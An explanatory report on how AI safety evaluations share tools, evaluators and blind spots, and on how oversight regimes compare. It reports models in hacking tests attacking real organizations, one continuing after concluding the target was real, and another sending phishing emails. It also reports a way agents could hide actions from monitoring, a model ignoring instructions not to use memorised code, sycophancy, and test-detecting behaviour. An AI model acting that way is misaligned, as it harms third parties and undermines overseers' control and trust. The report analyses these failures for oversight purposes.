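The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its testing software, in May 2024. An Inspect test has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the program prompts the model and which tools the model can use, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Inspect can run the model's commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and it saves a transcript of every attempt. The same test works on models from different developers. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, supplies ready-made tests.

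Apollo Research announced in 2024 that it was adopting Inspect, and METR has been moving to it from its own program, Vivaria. Readers may therefore take the two organizations' results to be entirely separate when both used Inspect to produce them. METR's move also leaves one fewer program in regular use to check Inspect against.

Anyone can read Inspect's code, and its public changelog lists many bug fixes, but not any published scores the bugs affected. An overseer has to compare the list with the version it used and, if necessary, run its tests again.

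A case involving different software illustrates how much a scoring rule can matter. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), by Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, investigated why Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower on Hugging Face's public ranking than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model scored 48.8% with the ranking's software, a popular program called the EleutherAI harness, and about 64% with two other programs. The harness compared how likely the model was to write out each full answer, whereas the other two used only the letters A to D. People noticed the problem because they also had scores from other software. Comparing models within the ranking would not have exposed it, since they were all scored with the harness.

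### A few evaluators with the same clients

Developers also hire many of the same evaluators. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document it published with the model in August 2025, reports tests by METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Pattern Labs. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients of Pattern Labs, which is now called Irregular. The table gives documented examples rather than complete client lists, so a dash doesn't mean that an evaluator has never worked with a government.

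| Evaluator | Main subjects | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Ability to act autonomously | OpenAI, Anthropic | Partner of the UK taskforce in 2023, as ARC Evals |
| Apollo Research | Deception and hidden goals | OpenAI, Anthropic | Partner of the UK taskforce in 2023 |
| Irregular | Hacking | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | — |
| SecureBio | Biological weapons | OpenAI, Anthropic | — |
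| Redwood Research | Monitoring and control of agents | OpenAI | Joint research with the UK institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, biology, safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic | Part of the UK government |
| CAISI (renamed CAISSI in September 2026) | Hacking and other security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI | Part of the US government |

Some of these relationships involve much more than a single test. The UK institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, in an ongoing collaboration that OpenAI did not tie to one launch. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from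 the company's monitoring.

Most evaluators specialise, so a developer with four of them doesn't necessarily get four opinions on any one danger. SecureBio's biologists, for example, are unlikely to notice a mistake in Irregular's hacking tests. The government institutes also test for hacking, which gives some protection, but Irregular's clients still depended on Irregular alone to build its test environment properly.

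### Tests that reached real organizations

In 2026 a mistake in Irregular's environment affected tests of models from four developers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but the connection was open. In a small number of runs, the models attacked real organizations.

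Anthropic's incidents involved Irregular, the same firm as in Meta's and Google's cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) named Irregular in the first three, and EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that a fourth, disclosed in September, also involved the firm.

| Developer and model | Date of test | What the model reached | Made public |
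|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | A third party's system | September |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including a database | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 15 systems that ran its malicious software package | 30 July |
| Anthropic, internal research model | April or later | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | 30 July |
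| Google, Gemini | May | Three websites, with guessed or publicly exposed credentials | September |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | An outside service, where it changed a website's database | 5 August |
| OpenAI, model not named | Not published | A website with the same name as the fictional target | 4 August |

The models behaved differently once there were signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four affected runs, although it had concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real. Anthropic's internal model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Google said that Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

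Anthropic found its first three cases only because it searched for them after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. The three cases came from six of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500), so a check of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them. Anthropic later explained that its review missed the January case because it had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access.

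Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular two days later (OpenAI, 2026), and Google heard at about the same time. Google decided it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and its case became public only in September. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined to answer when asked on 7 August whether other clients were affected. A firm that serves several developers may be the only party that can connect their incidents, in which case everyone else depends on its willingness to do so.

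### One cause or several

Irregular attributed the incidents to a single evaluation scenario. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers chose a fictional company name that matched a little-known real domain, and that their usual check missed the match. This explanation fits Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case and OpenAI's case, which may have involved the same real company. It doesn't explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets, and Anthropic states that its first three incidents each used a different fictional scenario. An expert quoted by The Record objected that a shared root cause "is not the same thing as a single incident."

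All of these attacks depended on the open connection to reach a real organization, but other errors contributed. Irregular chose an unlucky name, Anthropic's prompt didn't limit where the model could look for the hidden text, and neither company watched the logs closely enough during the tests. As evidence of how well evaluators contain their tests, the four developers' reports mostly show one failure at one firm. They are better evidence about the developers, each of which relied on the firm's environment and didn't find the open connection in time.

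An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in late July had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers. GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view, so the two developers' tests affected each other. Even without a configuration error, a shared test can mix up the results of models that overseers think they are assessing separately.

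Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the firm fixed the configuration the same day, and Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests. In early November the firm was still preparing a paper on safer methods, with no publication date. Anthropic promised more monitoring and closer checks on its suppliers. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its internet controls and began monitoring evaluations as they run. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

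### Wrong answers and memorised ones

Faults in question sets can spread further than the effects of a break-in because anyone can download a public set. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked thousands of questions from the test used in the Hugging Face ranking. They estimated that 6.5% of all the questions had errors, such as a wrong official answer or unclear wording. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. A model that answered correctly would have lost marks wherever the official answer was wrong, and every overseer using the set would have underestimated the model in the same way.

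Models can also memorise published test questions during training. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing new problems in the style of a popular test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this, so a high score on a public test doesn't prove memorisation.

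In a more recent example, Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on its ability to find flaws planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs, the memorised code only supported a finding the model had already made, so not all of them were false successes. But a model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change by comparison, which won't help it find an unknown flaw in a program it has never seen. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this problem, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even after being told not to.

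Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, so they tend to cause false alarms in tests for dangerous abilities. In a test of safe behaviour, they would make the model look safer than it is and falsely reassure every overseer that used the test.

In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched one remedy, the AI Technology Evaluation programme. Developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data, in an environment that keeps the data from leaking into training. The programme does little yet to help test for dangerous abilities, because its first three tasks concern image analysis, according to NIST's launch announcement. Using the same data and scoring for everyone makes results comparable, but an error in the answer key would affect every participant, and outsiders couldn't point it out because they can't see the questions.

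The same trade-off applies to DualChem, the set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with the American centre. New questions are useful because existing models can't have trained on them. If Scale publishes them all, later models may learn the answers, but if it keeps them private, fewer chemists can check the answer key. The virology questions in MMLU are a good reason to want that check. Scale could publish part of the set and keep the rest private, then look for models that do suspiciously well on the public part.

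### Why overseers should still share tools

If every overseer wrote its own software, their mistakes would vary more, but there would probably be more of them. A new institute with a dozen staff can start testing with Inspect in days and read code that others have already used and corrected. Shared software also makes results easier to compare. The UK institute could report that one model finished its simulated attack more often than another because both had faced the same network under the same limits. Sharing can also speed up corrections. Anthropic's discovery reached OpenAI through Irregular within two days.

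Overseers can keep most of these benefits if they sometimes change one part of a test. They could run a sample of tasks through a second program, as happened by accident with LLaMA 65B, or replace some of the published questions with new ones. If the score changes a lot, they should find out why before relying on it. For a hosted environment, the client could try to open an outside website from the test machine before the model starts. This takes a minute and might have exposed Irregular's open connection.

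Some faults will still emerge months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a client should then be able to learn whether its own tests ran on the faulty configuration. This requires the evaluator to record the version and settings used for every run. Overseers that use Inspect or a public question set could keep the same record themselves and publish it with their scores, so that anyone who finds a fault can tell which results to doubt.

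## Whether oversight regimes agree in substance or only in vocabulary

An oversight regime is a jurisdiction's rules on AI and the bodies that apply them. It is harder to tell whether two regimes agree than whether two institutes run the same test software. Officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing all promise safe AI, but they may have different dangers in mind, impose different duties, or enforce similar duties very differently.

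Sociologists have struggled since 1983 to decide which kind of likeness to measure. DiMaggio and Powell described growing likeness as a fall in variation "around some central dimension" but didn't specify the dimension. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain that later researchers chose their own, with mixed results. One team found that American schools were more alike in structure high up in the administration than lower down, closer to the teaching. Another found college physics textbooks more alike than sociology textbooks. Anyone studying AI oversight must also choose what to compare, and will probably find more agreement among national strategies than among inspections.

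The answer can depend on the measure, even for a single set of organizations. In *Escape from the iron cage?*, Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge (2009) distinguished compliance (doing what the pressure demands) from convergence (moving toward a common practice). Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that the study found a lot of compliance but much less convergence in UK public organizations.

Organizations can easily comply with the same demand without becoming more similar. Suppose a government presses two councils to consult residents more often, and one goes from 2 consultations a year to 6 while the other goes from 10 to 14. Both have complied, but they still differ by 8 consultations a year. Similarly, a law can make every large developer write a safety framework without making the frameworks any more alike.

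### Four levels of agreement

Regimes can agree or differ at four levels:

- words, meaning the risks and principles that their documents name
- formal duties, meaning what somebody must do about those risks
- actual practice, meaning what officials, auditors and engineers do
- what is left out, meaning the harms that nobody has to look for and nobody does look for.

In an invented example, two regimes name the same five risks. The first imposes nine duties and the second seven, and three of these are shared. A simple measure of overlap divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. The overlap is 5/5, or 1.0, for risks, and 3/(9 + 7 − 3) = 3/13, or about 0.23, for duties. An official who reads only the risk lists will see complete agreement where a company lawyer who has to carry out the duties sees hardly any.

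The second score is also fragile, because it depends on how a researcher counts duties. If each of the three shared duties is counted as two, the regimes have 12 and 10 duties and share 6, which raises the overlap to 6/16, or 0.38.

To compare omissions, the researcher needs a list of harms from a source outside both regimes, such as the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. If the five named risks match five of those subdomains, and all 13 duties concern only those five, then both regimes omit the same 19, even though they disagree about duties.

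### What governments write

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) is the largest of the recent text studies. Faveri and Bhasin searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found them in 95. After excluding strategies that were not public or not in English, they analysed 74, along with regional strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. An updated strategy counts separately, so the 74 documents come from fewer than 74 countries. They read the documents once to build a list of themes and again to record which themes each one contained.

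| Theme | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Nearly every government that published a strategy endorsed ethical AI, but fewer than 30 strategies focus on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. So most of these governments did not plan, at least in that document, to make ethical AI a legal duty. Faveri and Bhasin warn that this can become "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without acting on it.

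These counts are good evidence of a shared vocabulary but poor evidence about oversight, since many of the strategies are mostly plans for economic growth. A single sentence on ethics also counts as much as a chapter, and Faveri and Bhasin don't mention a check by a second reader when they describe their coding.

Their claim that similarity grew faster after 2020 is weaker still. They plotted the number of strategies with each theme by year of publication, but the sample has 18 strategies from 2019 and only 5 from 2022. If 17 of the 2019 strategies and all 5 of the 2022 strategies had mentioned ethics, the plotted number would fall from 17 to 5 even though the share rose from 94% to 100%. Faveri and Bhasin recognised the problem but decided that percentages would also mislead because some years have so few strategies.

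They also found that African countries' strategies matched their regional strategy most closely. They suggest that governments with little AI expertise used it as a template, which would be mimetic pressure. Copying is harder to establish in Europe because the Irish and Italian strategies they cite as matching the EU's priorities date from 2024, and the EU's own strategy dates from 2025, although it grew out of a 2018 plan.

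### The same word in different company

Counting themes can't reveal whether two governments mean the same thing by "safety". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, approached that question by looking at which words appear near it. They collected official texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program then moved a window of 15 words through each text and scored every pair of words:

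score = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two words appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means neither ever appears without the other. Guo and Zhang also linked the words into networks and calculated which terms had the most influential connections.

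| Jurisdiction | Words closest to "safety" | Most influential terms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name. The EU certifies products, which outside organizations called notified bodies check. The United States tries to make systems perform reliably in each sector, and China protects social order. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and think technical adjustments can't overcome it.

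The European result draws on plenty of text, since "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety". The American result is much less reliable because "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows. When a 15-word window moves forward one word at a time, a single use of a word produces 15 windows. The two strongest American associations therefore seem to depend on one use of each word, quite possibly in the same sentence. "Harm", with 657 windows, is much better attested near "safety" in the American texts, and it is fairly close to the European concern with health.

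Translation also complicates the comparison, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the shared vocabulary exists only in English. Vocabulary also depends on the type of text. The term "conformity assessment" will appear more often in a product law than in an executive order, even if the drafters of both worry about the same dangers.

The conclusion that coordination is close to impossible goes too far. The United States and the EU both belong to the international network of institutes that agreed on common testing guidance in July 2026. Their officials could agree on how to test a model even though their governments' texts put "safety" next to different words. China is not a member, so this example doesn't show whether coordination with China is possible.

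### Duties that look interchangeable

Companies that work under several regimes often use crosswalks, tables that match each clause of one standard or law with its nearest equivalent in another. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) examines what such tables hide when they cover ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023. Its comparison of the official texts found real agreement on five points. All three treat oversight as continuous, centre on risk management, require documentation, expect human oversight, and address suppliers.

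The AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in what they govern and how they judge risk. If a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, the AI Act classes the system as high-risk because credit scoring is on its list of high-risk uses. Under the NIST framework, the bank would measure the risk in context and might find little left after adding safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether the bank has a sound process for managing such questions. The bank could truthfully report "risk management" under all three and mean something different each time. Dhiman recommends recording all three verdicts so that a favourable internal measurement never displaces a legal duty.

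He also maps the three texts onto eight areas of governance, and each text has an entry in every area. That overlap is less impressive than it sounds because he derived the areas from the same texts, a method that would probably miss any subject all three ignore. His work is conceptual, and he hasn't yet tried it on a company's real systems.

Dhiman does identify one gap common to all three texts, which in his judgment only partly address general-purpose AI and agents. They share roughly the same weakness even though they differ in legal force, subject and ideas of risk.

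### What happens in practice

None of these studies observed an inspection or an engineer at work, and Guo and Zhang warn that practice may be decoupled from the texts. Some of the events described earlier suggest that the two can differ. The American testing centre kept almost exactly the same list of tasks while it stopped publishing its research, so a comparison of documents would have shown no change. During the hacking tests that Irregular hosted, the models' instructions ruled out internet access, but the connection was open. That was a mistake rather than decoupling, since nobody adopted the rule for show, but it would mislead a reader of the rules in much the same way.

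Developers' frameworks could be decoupled too. Anthropic's separate compliance framework is a reason to investigate this but doesn't prove it. A proper check would follow one promise through the records. If a developer promises to test every model for biological risks before release, an auditor could establish whether the test came before the release, whether the tested version was the one released, and whether anyone moved the threshold after seeing the score. The audits Illinois will require from 2028 could produce this kind of evidence.

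Research on other organizations gives reason to suspect that oversight regimes may agree only in vocabulary. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study in which companies' market value rose when they adopted a respected practice, whether or not they carried it out. In another study they describe, the companies that had not made a promised change proclaimed it most fervently. If developers behave similarly, emphatic language in a framework is not a sign that staff follow it.

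The same review also describes a more hopeful pattern, in which American employers created equal-opportunity offices largely for appearance, but the people they hired tried to do the job properly, and over time the offices changed employers' practices. A safety team that a developer sets up to satisfy a law may likewise take its work seriously.

A regime can also carry out its rules fully and still achieve little, which Bromley and Powell call means-end decoupling. Their example is a university that faithfully runs a system for monitoring quality while knowing that the system measures quality badly. Similarly, the developer in the auditing example faithfully ran monthly tests on a filter that patient users could get past. Wijen, another researcher in the review, argues that this is especially likely where outsiders find it hard to see causes and effects, because the strict rules that secure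 compliance also remove the flexibility people need to reach the goal. Causes and effects in AI are hard for outsiders to see. Two regimes could therefore match in words, duties and practice, and both could still fail.

### Why the same pressures can drive regimes apart

Beckert argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, and competition too, can preserve or create differences between organizations as well as make them alike.

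Power makes institutions alike when those who hold it are willing and able to impose a model, as the United States did with democratic reforms in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Colonial rulers had just as much power but gave their subjects different political institutions from those at home because they had no interest in making them the same. Professional training helped bring American competition law to Germany through economists sponsored by the occupation authorities. Yet policymakers in France, Britain and the United States, starting from similar conditions, designed their nineteenth-century railways according to different national ideas of good policy. Imitation depends on whether people regard the model as legitimate. German lawmakers once rejected a British-style estate tax because they considered it foreign. Competition can push countries toward the cheapest arrangement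 or lead them to specialise.

The United States, the EU and China are a reasonable test of the argument. European law applies to American developers who sell in Europe, and OpenAI uses the EU's wording in one of its frameworks. But the American government has told its testing centre to resist foreign regulation of American technology. European power has thus shaped the wording of a company's document while the American government resists. Beckert's account allows for this combination, but a simple theory of coercion doesn't.

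Beckert points out that reformers prefer rules that fit the ones they already have. The EU, for example, put AI into its existing system for certifying products. Guo and Zhang's Chinese texts associate safety with evaluation, risk grading and filing (registering a service with the authorities). They place the main responsibility on those who provide AI services. This approach suits a state already concerned with controlling information. Like the EU's approach, it involves checks by or for the authorities, though the stated purposes differ.

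Competition is the hardest of the four to judge. If 59 of 74 national strategies aim at leadership in AI, governments have a motive to loosen their rules together, and the EU has postponed some of the duties it imposes. But the EU cited delays in standards as a reason, and it could still try to make strict rules a selling point.

Beckert's argument passes this test, though perhaps too easily. He admits that his conditions are "relatively vague", and because each of his four mechanisms can work in two directions, the argument can fit almost any outcome after the fact. A stricter version would predict that duties stay different where a government already has its own institutions, and that tests become alike where the same specialists advise both sides. The United States and the EU roughly fit this prediction, since their laws differ while overseers in both worry about hacking and biological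 weapons. The prediction remains open for China, because the word networks show that evaluation matters but not what the evaluators test for.

### Comparing what regimes leave out

The fourth level matters most for shared blind spots, and agreement or disagreement at the other levels is an unreliable guide to it. For example, the EU's and the American states' compute thresholds differ tenfold and impose different duties, but all of them leave out inference.

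Different duties help if at least one is open-ended. The EU Code requires developers to search for risks beyond its list, and if they do, they could find a harm that California's definition excludes. Different purposes may help too. A Chinese regulator who examines AI output for its effect on public order might notice a large influence campaign, a danger that the laws of California and New York don't name. But the same regulator would be a poor safeguard against manipulation by the state.

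A harm that is missing from one document may be covered by another in the same regime. Only 15 of the 74 national strategies have national security as a goal, but Faveri and Bhasin note that governments often deal with it elsewhere, as Canada does in its defence strategy. A fair comparison has to cover all of a country's relevant rules.

Researchers could settle the question by taking a list of harms written by someone other than a regulator and recording, for each regime and each harm, whether any document names it, whether anyone has a duty to look for it, and whether anyone looked in the past year. Two people should code each regime independently, and they should do the same for earlier years to find out whether the regimes' gaps are becoming more alike. Establishing whether anyone looked would require inspection reports, audit findings and test records, many of which are confidential.

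Two regimes could omit some of the same harms by chance. If each left out 10 of 24 harms at random, they would have about four omissions in common (10 × 10 ÷ 24). Nine in common would make a shared cause much more likely, though that cause might be a sensible judgment that those nine harms are minor. Real incidents would help researchers test that judgment, because for each one they could check which regimes had already required somebody to look for that kind of failure. The attack on Hugging Face would be a good first case, since they could check whether any rule in force that July made somebody responsible for what agents could reach during a test.

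## How developers respond when every overseer checks the same things

If no overseer checks for a particular harm, a developer gets no credit for working to prevent it. Shared criteria could therefore make that harm more likely, as well as leave it undetected, because they give the developer a reason to move staff to the dangers that overseers check.

### The multitask model

Economists call this a multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. The paper opens with the example of a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

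The opponents can be right, because rewarding one task discourages spending time on any other. A teacher who spends an hour on creative writing gives up the pay that an hour of drilling would have earned. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even when the test is accurate.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between two risks. Overseers check the first, such as help with biological weapons, but nobody checks the second, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The developer spends *a* units on the checked risk and *b* on the unchecked one, and tries to make this sum as large as possible:

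w√a + √b, where a + b = 100

The weight *w* is how much more the developer values progress on the checked risk than on the unchecked one. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The unchecked risk has a weight of 1 rather than 0 because the developer has reasons besides the checks to care about it. The developer does best when a/b = w², because shifting a little effort from one risk to the other would then gain it nothing.

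| Situation | Effort on first risk | Effort on second risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers check only the first risk (w = 3) | 90 | 10 |
| More overseers check the same risk (w = 5) | 96 | 4 |
| Another overseer gives the second risk equal weight | 50 | 50 |

If the square roots measure protection, the extra overseers in the second row increase protection against the first risk by about 3% and reduce protection against the second by 38%. Moving from the first row to the third more than doubles protection against the second risk but reduces protection against the first by a quarter. That would be a poor trade if the first risk were a pandemic and the second were minor.

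The most important assumption is the fixed total of 100 units. If the developer could instead buy as much effort as it liked at a constant price, again starting with 90 units on the checked risk and 10 on the other, raising *w* to 5 would increase effort on the checked risk to 250 units and leave the other at 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume something in between, with extra effort becoming more expensive as the total grows. This probably describes AI developers fairly well, because they can raise money quickly but can't as easily find more specialists or more days before a release.

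The example also assumes that work on one risk does nothing for the other, but a tool that engineers build to find hackers in chat records might also help find users in distress. Extra overseers raise *w* only if each one's verdict matters separately to the developer, so a second institute that simply accepts the first one's report wouldn't change the developer's priorities.

Weakening the incentive for the measured task, as a fixed wage does, would be reckless if that task is preventing biological attacks. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly give unchecked risks to a separate team and bar managers from reassigning its members before a launch. An overseer could ask for such a team without knowing how to measure the risks it works on.

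### Evidence from product teams and research papers

Developers have to choose between risks. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for users. When they explained how they ranked risks, 14 developers mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 mentioned whether people would use the product, and 11 mentioned compliance with regulations. One put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now."

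However, safety work at IBM competed with product features as well as with other safety work. One team had postponed a safeguard because it "prioritized other functionalities first." A new legal check might therefore take engineers away from features rather than from work on other risks, which would increase the total amount of safety work. The interviews don't show which happens more often. They also come from one company's product teams, whose priorities may differ from those of the developers that train the most advanced models.

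Published research is similarly biased toward some risks. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 AI safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

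Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the figure for universities was only 6%. University researchers don't have to get a model past an overseer or sell it, so much of the neglect must have another cause. One cause Strauss and colleagues emphasise is that outsiders can't get data on how people use the models. Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort because companies keep some of their safety work private.

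### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

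OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before release. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experts tried the model by hand. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. For potentially frontier models, the company also checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A small number of users then tried the update and seemed to like it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results with users.

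OpenAI's account is reliable on the missing test and the overruled doubts, because a company has little reason to invent either. The cause is less certain. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy but didn't, partly through neglect and partly because the problem surprised it. It had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. But it had not expected the combined effect of the changes, and it said that far fewer people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier.

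The multitask model explains the training error better than it explains the missing sycophancy test. The new training signal rewarded users' approval, which is easy to measure, and OpenAI's model gave more agreeable but less candid answers. OpenAI does not say that it lacked the test because it was busy with the dangers overseers cared about. The tests that could block a release are consistent with that explanation, but the decisive evidence for launching was users' approval rather than a regulator's. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when it could not measure them precisely, though no law yet required either step.

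### Lawsuits over vulnerable users

In 2024 a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that Character.AI agreed to a settlement, which ends a case without a court deciding whether the allegations are true.

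The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions and that the company put profits before children's safety. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of it. The company also claims that he began having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

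Whether the chatbots caused the deaths at issue in the lawsuits remains in dispute. A finding against OpenAI would not prove that it ignored such risks entirely. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it already tested how models answered questions about suicide and health. But a test of single answers could miss a harm that develops over months of conversation.

The cases have changed what overseers check. In October 2025, California passed a law that requires chatbot operators to have safeguards and lets people sue over failures (TAG24, *Newsom signs first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures*). In September 2026, the state also required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026). New York's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, bars companion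 chatbots from "flattery or sycophancy" with minors.

These rules should shift some effort toward the second risk, as in the last row of the table. But New York's act doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, according to The Indian Express's *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. Developers may therefore focus on the parts of the law that are easier to check, such as whether a chatbot claims to be human.

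### Meeting a test and cheating on it

A developer that neglects risks that no overseer checks isn't cheating, even if the result is harmful. Diesel emissions testing in Europe shows how harm can occur without cheating. Until 2017, carmakers tested new models in a laboratory, on a fixed driving cycle with gentle acceleration and mild temperatures. Engineers tuned engines for those conditions, and the rules allowed much of this. Many cars met the limits in the laboratory but polluted far more on the road.

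Volkswagen went much further. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software that recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The cars ran their full emission controls only during the test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

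An engine tuned for gentle driving really is cleaner when driven gently, and a regulator who knows the test conditions can guess where it will do worse. Volkswagen's test results were false even for gentle driving, because its cars polluted more at the same speeds on ordinary roads. Harder cases fall between these two, such as manufacturers that reduced exhaust cleaning in cold weather and said this protected the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius was a "defeat device", the legal term for equipment that undermines emission controls.

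An AI developer is optimizing for the test if it trains its filter mainly on the kinds of dangerous requests that evaluators are known to use. Recognising an evaluator's account and applying a stricter filter only to that account would be cheating. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could produce the same false result without anyone at the company intending it.

Official laboratories could have repeated the standard emissions test indefinitely without finding Volkswagen's software. The evidence came from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), for which Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on real roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, while the third car mostly met it.

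### Can more rules mean less control?

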